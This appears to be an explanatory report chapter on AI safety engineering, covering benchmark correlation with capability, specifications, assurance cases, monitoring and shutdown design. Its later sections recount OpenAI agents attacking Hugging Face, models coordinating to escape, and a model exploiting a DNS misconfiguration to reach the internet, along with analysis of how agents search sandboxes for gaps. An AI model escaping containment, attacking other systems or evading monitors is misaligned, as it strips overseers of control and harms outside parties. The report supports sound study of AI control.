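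Chen and colleagues then tried a more realistic case, in which a weaker model had to repair a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only some of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found roughly 2,400 training examples that brought Opus's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little data, although the score covers only the ten faults that Sonnet was trying to fix.

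The experiment didn't test whether repairs survive a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks. If they don't, developers would have to repeat them whenever they trained the model for new abilities. The safety team would then need to know about every change, as Boeing's assessors should have known about each revision of MCAS.

Bowkis and colleagues raise a more basic problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check, so automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident that a model was aligned when it wasn't. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check, because they chose faults that existing tests can measure. They also note that some faults may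 appear only when an agent works for days, which makes testing for them slow and expensive.

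## Safety benchmarks and general capability

The researchers who had AI agents repair faults in language models also checked whether the repaired models had kept their general abilities. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) had already proposed that anyone who claims to improve AI safety should measure both safety and general capability. With both measurements, researchers can test whether a piece of work advances safety without advancing capability, instead of arguing by analogy with bridge engineering.

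### Doing better than the default

Hendrycks and Mazeika compare a starting model, A, with two others. B does better than A on a safety test but has the same general capabilities, while C does better on both. They think B is more clearly an improvement than C, because extra intelligence can help a model avoid mistakes but can also make it more destructive or more useful to criminals. They call C's extra capability a "capabilities externality", meaning a side effect of the safety work. They want researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, which is close to what Christiano means by differential progress.

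To judge whether a method improves the balance between safety and capabilities, researchers need to know how much safer ordinary progress would have made the model. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those in its training data. Image classifiers usually get better at this as they become more accurate. If each extra point of accuracy typically brings one extra point of detection, a method that raises accuracy from 70 to 80 percent and detection from 60 to 70 percent leaves the balance unchanged, because any other way of gaining ten points of accuracy would typically have done the same. Raising detection to 70 percent while accuracy stays at 70 percent would improve the balance. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that such improvements are possible in image classifiers.

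By this standard, much work on human feedback looks doubtful. One argument is that training a model on users' preferences about summaries and computer code amounts to making it more intelligent, since users prefer smarter models. Truthfulness has a similar problem, because a model can become more truthful just by knowing more. Suggested alternatives are to work on honesty or on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

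Some researchers reply that they need more capable systems to study the most serious safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that other people will build those systems anyway, and that safety researchers have plenty of other problems to work on in the meantime. Christiano's admission that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF supports this answer. Hendrycks and Mazeika are also sceptical of organisations that trust their own motives and so want to race ahead. They doubt that anyone could reliably keep a lead, and think that more money for safety research might reduce the risk at least as much.

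Testing a method this way is fairly simple if researchers can train the same model with and without it. But they also have to choose a safety test, and some safety tests may mostly measure capability.

### Reducing capability to one number

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for safety benchmarks (sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers) that reward any model that is more capable. Most of the group, which included Hendrycks and Mazeika, worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The title, adapted from "greenwashing", means presenting an advance in capability as an advance in safety, which a company can easily do with such a benchmark.

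Their method has three steps:

1. They put models' scores on capability benchmarks into a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because its scores were more spread out.
2. They found the table's first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the columns that varies most from model to model. Each model's value on this combination is its capability score.
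3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Here is an invented example with five models, two capability benchmarks and two safety benchmarks:

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks resisted |
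|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | −2.0 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 60 | −0.5 | 42 | 45 |
| C | 30 | 80 | 0.0 | 38 | 80 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 0.5 | 55 | 50 |
| E | 60 | 90 | 2.0 | 61 | 60 |

Model A scores 20 points below average in both maths and reading. The standard deviation of each test is about 14.1 points, so A's rescaled score is −1.41 on both. When there are only two tests and they are positively correlated, the first principal component weights them equally, and the capability score is their sum divided by √2:

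(−1.41 − 1.41) ÷ 1.41 = −2.0

The maths and reading scores have a correlation of 0.7, and the single capability score captures 85 percent of the variation in the two columns.

The rank correlation depends on the difference d between each model's two ranks. With n models it is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that B and C are swapped, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For jailbreaks, the squared differences add up to 22 and the correlation is −0.1. A developer could therefore expect a better truthfulness score, but not a better jailbreak score, by building a more capable model. Five models are too few to prove much, though, because a random ranking would give a correlation of at least 0.9 about 4 percent of the time.

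Ren and colleagues used 12 capability benchmarks, which cover mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects. They tested 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which have had only pretraining. The models ranged from half a billion to 180 billion weights. The capability score captured 70.8 percent of the variation among the chat models and 78.3 percent among the base models, a large share for a single number. As a check, they estimated how much computation developers had used to train 21 of the chat models. Most safety benchmarks had a similar correlation with this estimate as with the capability score.

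### Which safety scores rose with capability

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that American students' mathematics scores on two rival college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, have a correlation of about 0.82. Their own capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. They treated anything below 0.4 as low. These are some of their results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

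| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long documents | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Resisting text designed to confuse older models | ANLI | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Answering very hard science questions | GPQA | 0.78 |
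| Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Obeying rules when a user tries to undermine them | RuLES Red Team | 0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding harmful choices in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

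"Safetywashing" found that about half of the safety benchmarks it covered correlated highly with general capability. Its list includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

The weapons result is almost true by definition, since a model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology. In the sycophancy tests, more capable models gave in to users more, although they might have been expected to stick to the right answer. The ETHICS result suggests that capable models know more about morality, but the sycophancy and adventure-game results suggest that this doesn't make them behave better. Ren and colleagues draw this distinction tentatively and warn against relying on it without measurements.

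Small choices in how researchers score a test can change the result completely. Calibration is a good example. Suppose one model says it is 60 percent confident in every answer and is right 60 percent of the time. A second always claims to be certain and is right 90 percent of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident. But the Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared gaps between stated probabilities and outcomes, favours the second model:

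- First model: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24
- Second model: 0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.10

A lower Brier score is better, so the second model scores better because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

If these correlations reflect the effects of capability, the bridge comparison holds for some safety properties but not others. Developers who care only about making a model more capable will probably also reduce its misconceptions, but that alone will not make it less sycophantic or more resistant to jailbreaks.

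### Do the correlations show cause?

The study has a companion forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. One reader objected that more capable models tend to come out later, when developers have more safety research to draw on. Developers with more money for computing may also spend more on safety. If five companies each spent 1 percent of their computing budget on teaching models to resist jailbreaks, and resistance depended on nothing else, their models would rank in the same order on capability and on resistance, even though all the resistance came from safety work.

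One author agreed that the correlations do not establish cause and that they depend on which models and capability benchmarks researchers choose. The author still defended the correlations as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow, and thought the method made most sense for models built with the same mix of techniques.

The results for base models partly answer the objection. Developers do most safety training after pretraining, so it can't explain much of the difference between base models. Among these models, capability still had a correlation of 0.70 with TruthfulQA and −0.66 with sycophancy. Safety spending is therefore probably not the main explanation for either result. Base models are less useful for judging jailbreak resistance, because developers haven't yet trained them to refuse requests.

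A bigger problem is that Ren and colleagues measured how benchmarks correlate with capability across released models, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed judging research methods. A benchmark can correlate highly with capability even if some training methods raise the score without making the model more capable, roughly as the automated repairs described in the previous section did. A low correlation also doesn't prove that research on a property has no effect on capability. For example, work on jailbreaks, like RLHF, may speed up AI development by making chatbots easier to sell.

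Researchers could avoid much of this confusion by comparing safety methods only on the same model. Ren and colleagues accept that, but doubt that people would stick to the rule once a benchmark became popular, because building a more capable model would be an easy way to raise the score. They prefer benchmarks with a built-in control for capability. Their evidence includes BBQ, a bias test with two versions. In one, the text doesn't contain the answer, so a model may fall back on a stereotype. In the other, the text contains the answer, so the test largely measures reading. Google DeepMind reported results from the second version as a safety result, although BBQ's creators meant it only as a comparison and its correlation with capability was 0.77.

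A benchmark that tracks capability can also measure something important for safety. The Cruise robotaxi, for example, needed better perception, which is a capability, to detect the woman it was dragging. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* proposes leaving such properties to capability researchers, since more capable models will probably improve on them anyway, and having safety researchers concentrate on problems that greater capability won't solve. The title refers to the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods which make good use of more computing power eventually beat cleverer ones that don't.

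This is sensible advice for someone choosing a research topic, but it depends on the improvement coming before the harm. A rank correlation can't show whether it will. If five models, from least to most capable, resist 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent of attacks, the correlation is perfect and none of them is safe. A reader of the post raised a related point about the slope of the relationship, which Ren and colleagues mention but make little use of. An author conceded that a benchmark on which scores barely differ is not very useful for safetywashing, even if it correlates highly with capability. The correlations can also change. According to the post, TruthfulQA had tracked model size less closely when models were weaker, and the authors expected a similar change with sycophancy.

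Ren and colleagues go further and define AI safety, as a field of machine-learning research, by goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". They complain that people often count a project as safety research just because a safety team did it or because its authors wanted a grant. But under their definition, anything that improves along with capability no longer counts as safety, which settles the argument about bridges in advance. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) uses a much broader definition. The largest group of the 383 papers it reviews deals with noisy or unusual data, which it counts as safety work in the tradition of reliability engineering. The narrow definition is more useful to a funder who wants to know where extra money would change something, though the broad one is closer to how engineers in other fields use the word "safety".

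### Results on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole Safetywashing method on the models of 2026, but several studies have tested its conclusions in other ways.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models take harmful actions when they work as agents. Its safety scores correlated only weakly (about 0.10) with the models' ratings on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and also among the most prone to harmful actions. Claude 4 Sonnet also had a high rating but was much less prone to them than most models rated above it. Ren and colleagues had earlier examined Chatbot Arena as a test of alignment and concluded that it mostly measured capability, and by 2025 other researchers were using it for that purpose.

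*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on several measures of agents' behaviour. Its capability score, which combined MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with GPQA, correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks. In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets, more capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. Adding models, for a total of 40, weakened this to −0.16, though the uncertainty was large enough that the change may not be real. Capability's correlation with resisting jailbreaks was 0.08 for the original models and 0.34 for 41 models. These results don't support the negative correlations Ren and colleagues found in 2024, but neither study shows that a capable model will be hard to jailbreak.

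They also found some evidence of a safety property that isn't just capability. The AgentHarm benchmark tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and a separate test measures whether jailbreaks get models to comply with harmful requests. Across 19 models, scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for capability, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so this is evidence of a fairly narrow property, not of safety in general.

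Companies' choices may explain much of the difference in safety between equally capable models. Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B both scored about 33 percent on GPQA, but on AgentHarm, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.81 for safety and Mixtral scored 0.24. However, AgentHarm counts an agent as safe if it tries to do something harmful and fails. The model with the best safety score in the comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, was also one of the least capable, so part of its score may have come from incompetence.

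Correlations from a few models can easily mislead. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and correctly recognising harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew groups of seven at random from the 18, about a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in magnitude.

How a test is scored mattered here too. One benchmark asks models to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. Its headline score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record and be right 52.7 percent of the time, which gives it

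2 × 1 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models did worse than this, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, but the share of harmless records that models correctly recognised correlated with it at only 0.16. Whether this kind of safety improves with capability therefore depends on how bad one considers a false alarm to be.

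The relationship between capability and safety can even reverse from one training task to another. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that the harmful behaviour models developed during reinforcement learning decreased with model capability in one training environment but increased with it in two others. The increase in one of those two depended heavily on a single very weak model.

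*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, attacks succeeded less often where models scored higher on a version of MMLU, with a correlation of −0.47. Removing the average for each model and each language weakened the correlation to −0.03. So when a model scored higher on MMLU in one language than those averages would predict, it was no safer in that language. The original correlation came from some models and languages doing better on both measures, perhaps because developers had done more safety training for them.

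These comparisons all assume that a safety benchmark measures what its name suggests. Desai, Truong and colleagues tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), using 53 models, 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks. They found that benchmarks for the same kind of safety often ranked the models quite differently, and that accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, had more in common with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Recent commercial releases often include no other bias benchmark, so the warning Ren and colleagues gave in 2024 seems to have had little effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika's balance is therefore easier to apply to one well-defined fault, such as sycophancy, than to "safety" as a whole.

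A safety benchmark may test a company's filters rather than its model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) includes perfect safety scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 because the companies' filters blocked the harmful prompts before they reached either model. These filters make the services safer for users, and the companies can change them without retraining the models. But the scores don't show how either model would respond to a harmful prompt that got past the filter.

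## General AI agents and the limits of the aircraft model

Engineers begin an airliner's safety assessment by listing its functions. Most of their later work depends on that list, including how many spare computers they install and how thoroughly they test each program. Nobody can write such a list for an AI agent meant to do almost any work a person can do on a computer. Some researchers think developers of these agents should copy as much aerospace practice as they can, while others think the practice makes little sense without the list.

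### Achiam's specification

In 2021 Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on Twitter that AI developers would "get there" if they adopted safety practices common in other professional engineering fields. Most people who worry about AI causing human extinction had rejected those practices, and he called this one of the dumbest mistakes a group of smart people had ever made. A year later he wrote that the most important thing they could do was write a specification. He imagined hundreds of pages setting out, for each area of use, how a system should behave and how much error was acceptable.

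An entry on medicine, for example, might require a chatbot to give the correct maximum safe dose of a common painkiller and to tell anyone who has exceeded it to get urgent help. It might allow no more than one error in 100,000 answers for either task, and testers could check whether the chatbot met these requirements.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Achiam in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes had worked as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, a NASA spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He did not build these things himself and doesn't claim to be an expert, but he saw how his colleagues worked:

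- They knew exactly what a device had to do in every situation they cared about. A sensor might have to report one quantity every few milliseconds, with no more than a stated amount of noise.
- They knew the conditions it would face, such as heat, vibration and, for a weapon, enemies trying to disable it.
- They had models that predicted the performance of the whole device from the properties of its parts, including what would happen when parts failed.
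- They used tests to check the models as well as the device. If a device survives a vibration test but shakes twice as much as the model predicted, the engineers have misunderstood something, even though the device passed.

They also assembled and inspected everything with great care, and their organisations investigated near misses. The models matter most when engineers can't test a device where they will use it. Nobody could test the probe's instrument inside the Sun's atmosphere beforehand, but it worked the first time.

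Byrnes thinks an advanced agent would fail to meet the first condition. He imagines telling an AI as capable as Jeff Bezos to found and run an innovative company. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. The agent would be valuable because it could find work that nobody had thought of. It would also make decisions too quickly and in too many places for people to judge each one.

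This is convincing for an agent that invents businesses, but less so for one that books flights or reconciles accounts, because developers can describe those jobs fairly well. Achiam's proposal has also partly come true. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that much of the safety work on chatbots like ChatGPT is now writing an enormous specification, which grows as the models become more capable. The commenter agrees with Byrnes about future systems but thinks this experience makes Byrnes's view hard for many people to accept.

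Byrnes still thinks developers need to learn from the other fields. An AI able to take control from people has to behave well the first time it gets the chance, just as the instrument had to work on its first pass through the Sun's atmosphere. He calls the engineers' practices "the bare minimum" for such a task, which he considers hopeless without them and still very difficult if developers adopt them. A specification for such a system would presumably describe its motives instead of its actions, but he admits that he doesn't know how to write one or test a system against it. He also thinks that no AI company has the time, the culture or the ability to do this kind of engineering. So he accepts much of Achiam's criticism, but directs it at OpenAI and its competitors.

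### Specifying what an agent must not do

Byrnes argues that it wouldn't help developers to specify only what an agent mustn't do, much as the law does for human executives, instead of how it should run a company. If a clever agent obeys only the letter of its rules, it will find loopholes however long the list is. For instance, an agent that may not delete files could overwrite them with blanks. If the agent obeys the spirit of the rules, developers don't need 300 pages of them, because "Don't do bad things" would be enough.

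The second half of the dilemma seems to overlook that someone with good intentions can still be unsure what a rule requires, and detailed rules help with that. A conscientious new accountant still needs to know the tax code. But Byrnes is right that a longer tax code won't make a dishonest accountant honest, and bad intentions are the problem he cares about most.

Another commenter suggests avoiding the dilemma with Nancy Leveson's methods for preventing industrial accidents. Engineers list the outcomes they want to avoid, then the states in which something outside the system's control could cause one. If a device must not be struck by lightning, they design the system so that the device is never outdoors in a thunderstorm. For an AI agent, the unwanted outcome might be a leak of customers' records, and the dangerous state would be one in which the agent can both read the records and send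 data out of the company. Engineers can rule out that combination without knowing what the agent is working on or whether it understands the rule.

This looks like the most promising part of aerospace practice to transfer, because it requires a specification of the agent's surroundings, not of its work. The rule makes agents less useful, since an agent that can't combine those two powers can't answer customers' questions about their own accounts by email. It also depends on the barrier working. A commenter who proposes a switch to cut off a data centre's electricity is similarly relying on the switch to work, although a switch is much easier to understand and test than a neural network.

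### Reliability on narrow tasks

Some commenters wanted engineers to make models reliable at narrower tasks, such as resisting a particular kind of attack 99.99 percent of the time. Reliable brakes make cars safer, even though they don't solve every problem that cars cause. Byrnes compared this approach to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres per hour. The car might be 99.99 percent reliable there but useless at high speed in cold rain. He thinks language models are much better at reliability, meaning consistent performance in a known situation, than at robustness, meaning good performance when the situation changes.

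Even if conditions don't change, a 99.99 percent chance of resisting each attack may not be enough for an agent that works for a long time. If the agent read 1,000 web pages that each contained an attack, it would have about a 10 percent chance of falling for at least one. An attacker would also reuse whichever attack worked. Another commenter, who had worked on large cloud systems, warned that beyond about 99.9 percent, each further improvement requires far more money than the last and forces engineers to leave out far more features.

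Using many imperfect agents to check one another might help, but even a small fraction of shared failures would remove most of the benefit, as it would with an airliner's control channels. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they probably share many of their mistakes.

### What safety engineers think is missing

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps and ask which ones developers could apply to AI. The table lists the steps, using an autopilot as the example, and shows why each is hard to apply to a general-purpose model.

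| Step | For an autopilot | For a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | The aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how they fail | Could be a hospital, a bank or a programmer's laptop |
| 2. State what the system must do | Hold the altitude within a certain range | Depends on what each user asks for |
| 3. Find the hazards | The nose drops without a command | Differ from one use to another |
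| 4. Write safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | Depend on the hazards |
| 5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard | Experts review the whole list | Hard to do without a known use |
| 6. Specify how the system works | Engineers write down the control rules | Training produces behaviour that nobody can fully explain |
| 7. Verify that it works as specified | Code reviews, analysis and tests | Testers can only try examples |
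| 8. Combine everything in a safety case | The builder argues that the aircraft is safe enough to fly | Inherits the gaps in the other steps |

Any system that relies on machine learning has trouble with the sixth and seventh steps. General-purpose models also have trouble with the first five, so Bloomfield and Rushby expect the companies that build products on these models to carry out those five steps. Similarly, the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself.

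They also point out that no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure to verify that its system met the requirements. The failures have come from the requirements themselves, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX, where Boeing did not deal properly with a false reading from one sensor. If requirements are the hardest part of making an autopilot safe, they are unlikely to be easy for an agent that does many different jobs. This makes Achiam's specification look more important, but also less likely to be complete.

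Tests can replace understanding only to a limited extent. If a model passes 10,000 random tests without failing, testers can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a billion times, they would need three billion tests, all resembling real use. Bloomfield and Rushby say current methods, including random tests and red-teaming (in which people try to provoke bad behaviour), give very low confidence. They don't think trying harder with the same methods will be enough for a system that could do serious damage.

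They mainly suggest surrounding the model with guards, which are simple, well-tested components that check what it does. This is the idea behind run-time assurance in cars. A nuclear plant's protection system can tell that the reactor core is leaving its safe range from a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, without a detailed picture of the core. They compare trying to make AI safe by adjusting the model itself to "the fox guarding the henhouse."

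For some agents, it is fairly clear what a guard should measure, such as how much money the agent spends, which machines it connects to and how much data it sends out. But no gauge would show that an agent has begun giving subtly bad advice to a government. To detect that, a guard would have to understand the advice about as well as the agent does, so it would no longer be simple.

Dobbe doubts that anyone can make a general-purpose model safe, and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He borrows Leveson's idea of the "curse of flexibility." The strength of steel limits what a bridge designer can build, but programmers can keep adding functions until nobody understands what the software should do, or even what it shouldn't. When something goes wrong, adding another layer of software is easier than reconsidering the design. Dobbe thinks organisations doing safety-critical work should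 often use simpler models that engineers can analyse.

That is good advice for a hospital choosing software to monitor patients, but it doesn't help much with agents that cause harm before anyone has chosen a use for them, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

### How an agent can fail safely

Several kinds of fallback are possible when an AI system reaches the edge of what its developers trust it to do. They could be steps in a graceful degradation, like the control laws of an A320:

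| Fallback | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines one request but still answers others | It also declines some harmless requests |
| Weaker model | A less capable model handles the request | Worse answers, perhaps from a model that is easier to trick |
| Reduced permissions | The agent can still read files, but can't change them or go online | It can't finish many tasks |
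| Shutdown | The agent stops | It may leave work half done |

OpenAI took several steps of this kind in its own research systems after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company first stopped its most advanced models from doing any research work in which they could run code or use internet-connected tools. It then restored code execution in a more limited form and assessed individual jobs before letting them resume.

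OpenAI also expanded a monitoring system that can lead to a shutdown. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The wider security changes also significantly delayed OpenAI's research.

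By November, OpenAI had built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The controls are part of the system that runs the models, so they don't depend on each research project having its own off-switch. If staff used the full hour that the August rules allowed, stopping the model would take about 1 percent of that time. Nearly all the rest would be spent noticing a problem and deciding whether it was real. A robotaxi's collision monitor has to do this in a fraction of a second, but its task is much simpler.

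Automatic pauses would be faster, but false alarms would interrupt a lot of harmless work. Suppose one agent run in 100,000 involves a serious attempt to break out, and a monitor flags 99 percent of those runs and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. In a million runs, it would raise about 10 genuine alarms and 1,000 false ones. If each alarm stopped a run for half an hour, the company would lose about 500 hours of work. Staff might also start dismissing alarms too quickly after seeing about 100 false ones for every real one.

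### When stopping does harm

Stopping an agent is harmless if it is only writing a report. But if it is moving a hospital's records to a new computer and deleting each original after copying it, stopping it halfway leaves neither computer with all the records. The standard solution for databases is to group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. This doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or making a payment that the recipient has already spent.

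Developers could tell agents to save irreversible steps until last and to keep their work in a state that someone else can take over. That would probably work well when an agent stops because of a power cut. It would help less when the monitor stops an agent because the agent may be hiding something, since nobody should then rely on its account of what remains to be done. A separate program would have to clean up, and it would need to know a lot about the job to do that safely. Self-driving cars have the same problem, because stopping safely requires much of the same understanding as driving.

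When someone interrupts an agent, removing some of its permissions may be better than shutting it down. If the agent can still read the hospital's records but can no longer delete them, it can explain what it was doing while a person checks its work. However, the records remain unfinished, and doctors may need them.

The hardest case is an agent that other people's safety depends on. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If all its models stopped at the first sign of trouble, the defenders would stop too, and an attacker might trigger a shutdown to disable them. Those agents would need to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working despite a fault, as an airliner's controls do. Their developers would have to achieve this without understanding the agents as well as aircraft engineers understand aircraft.

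### Isolation and the Hugging Face incident

Developers who don't trust an agent can run it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it from affecting anything outside. The July 2026 incident tested how well this works. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* attributes it to an OpenAI model that targeted Hugging Face while trying to complete a task. The agents attacked another company's systems as a way of doing their assigned work, so they weren't simply broken in the way a frozen sensor is.

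People made mistakes too. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's change to a more commercial structure, lists the decisions OpenAI's staff made: how to test a model of unknown capability, whether and how to supervise it, what to do after discovering that models were coordinating to escape, and how soon to restart after fixing only part of the problem. This supports Dobbe's view that safety belongs to the whole system, including people, because measuring the model alone would not have covered those decisions.

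OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone, but its improved isolation failed as well. On 20 September, a model in training used a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to get limited internet access and query a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, as Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. METR had also investigated the July incident. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

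Aerospace engineers usually calculate the strength of a barrier by estimating how often it will fail by chance. Ice can block three airspeed probes at once, but it doesn't search for the weakest one, whereas an AI agent can keep searching for a weakness in a barrier. Suppose a sandbox has one gap, and each attempt to get out has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. An agent that makes ten attempts has a 0.1 percent chance of escaping, but if 1,000 agents make ten attempts each, the chance that at least one escapes is about 63 percent. If the agents can communicate, the successful one can tell the others where the gap is.

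Security engineers have always had to think about intelligent opponents, so they are a better model here than aircraft designers. OpenAI now uses security engineering methods, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It trains its most advanced models in sandboxes with limited privileges, inside virtual machines (simulated computers that separate the work from the real one), on a network cut off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, so that its engineers can find the gaps first.

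This helps, but OpenAI is testing with models it already has, and the next model it needs to contain may be better at finding gaps. Byrnes makes the same point about gradual testing in general. If people feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, they would learn little from first testing one with a tenth of the power. The comparison is too strong for sandboxes, because engineers can close any gap that a model finds. But the warning is fair when the models find nothing, since a more capable model might still find a gap.

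OpenAI therefore combines isolation with monitoring and with training that makes models less inclined to escape. It relies more on isolation and monitoring early in development, when it knows less about how a model will behave. Once people are using the model, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, because an agent in an ordinary deployment needs internet access to be useful.

### Safety cases before training continues

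Eight days after the September escape, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star." It doubts that it can yet make such a case as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

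*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training as development. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* also required safeguards during development, but only once a model reached the "Critical" level of capability. Under the new proposal, developers would have to make a safety case for every frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, whatever the model's capability level.

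The Chinese journalist Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI intends this to work:

1. The team that wants to train the model documents how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it. Among other things, it looks for tasks that the model could cheat on and checks whether the model can tell when it is being tested.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
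3. Senior leaders review the result. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run it affects.
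5. After a serious incident, OpenAI investigates the cause, tells any outsiders who were affected and publishes its findings.

People who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that confirms them, and the written dissent addresses this danger. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it one of the two main dangers in this kind of work, along with complacency. The fourth step addresses the failure at Boeing, where the assessment of MCAS stopped at an early revision while the design kept changing. A model changes throughout training, so its safety case can become outdated even more quickly.

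Writing a safety case for a training run may be easier than writing one for a model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, and a training run has a single context, unlike a model for general use. OpenAI owns the computers, chooses the tasks, and knows which tools and networks are within reach. It can therefore do much of Bloomfield and Rushby's first step, which is impossible for a model that anyone might use for anything. However, the guidelines don't cover the use of finished models, either inside the company or by customers, as The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

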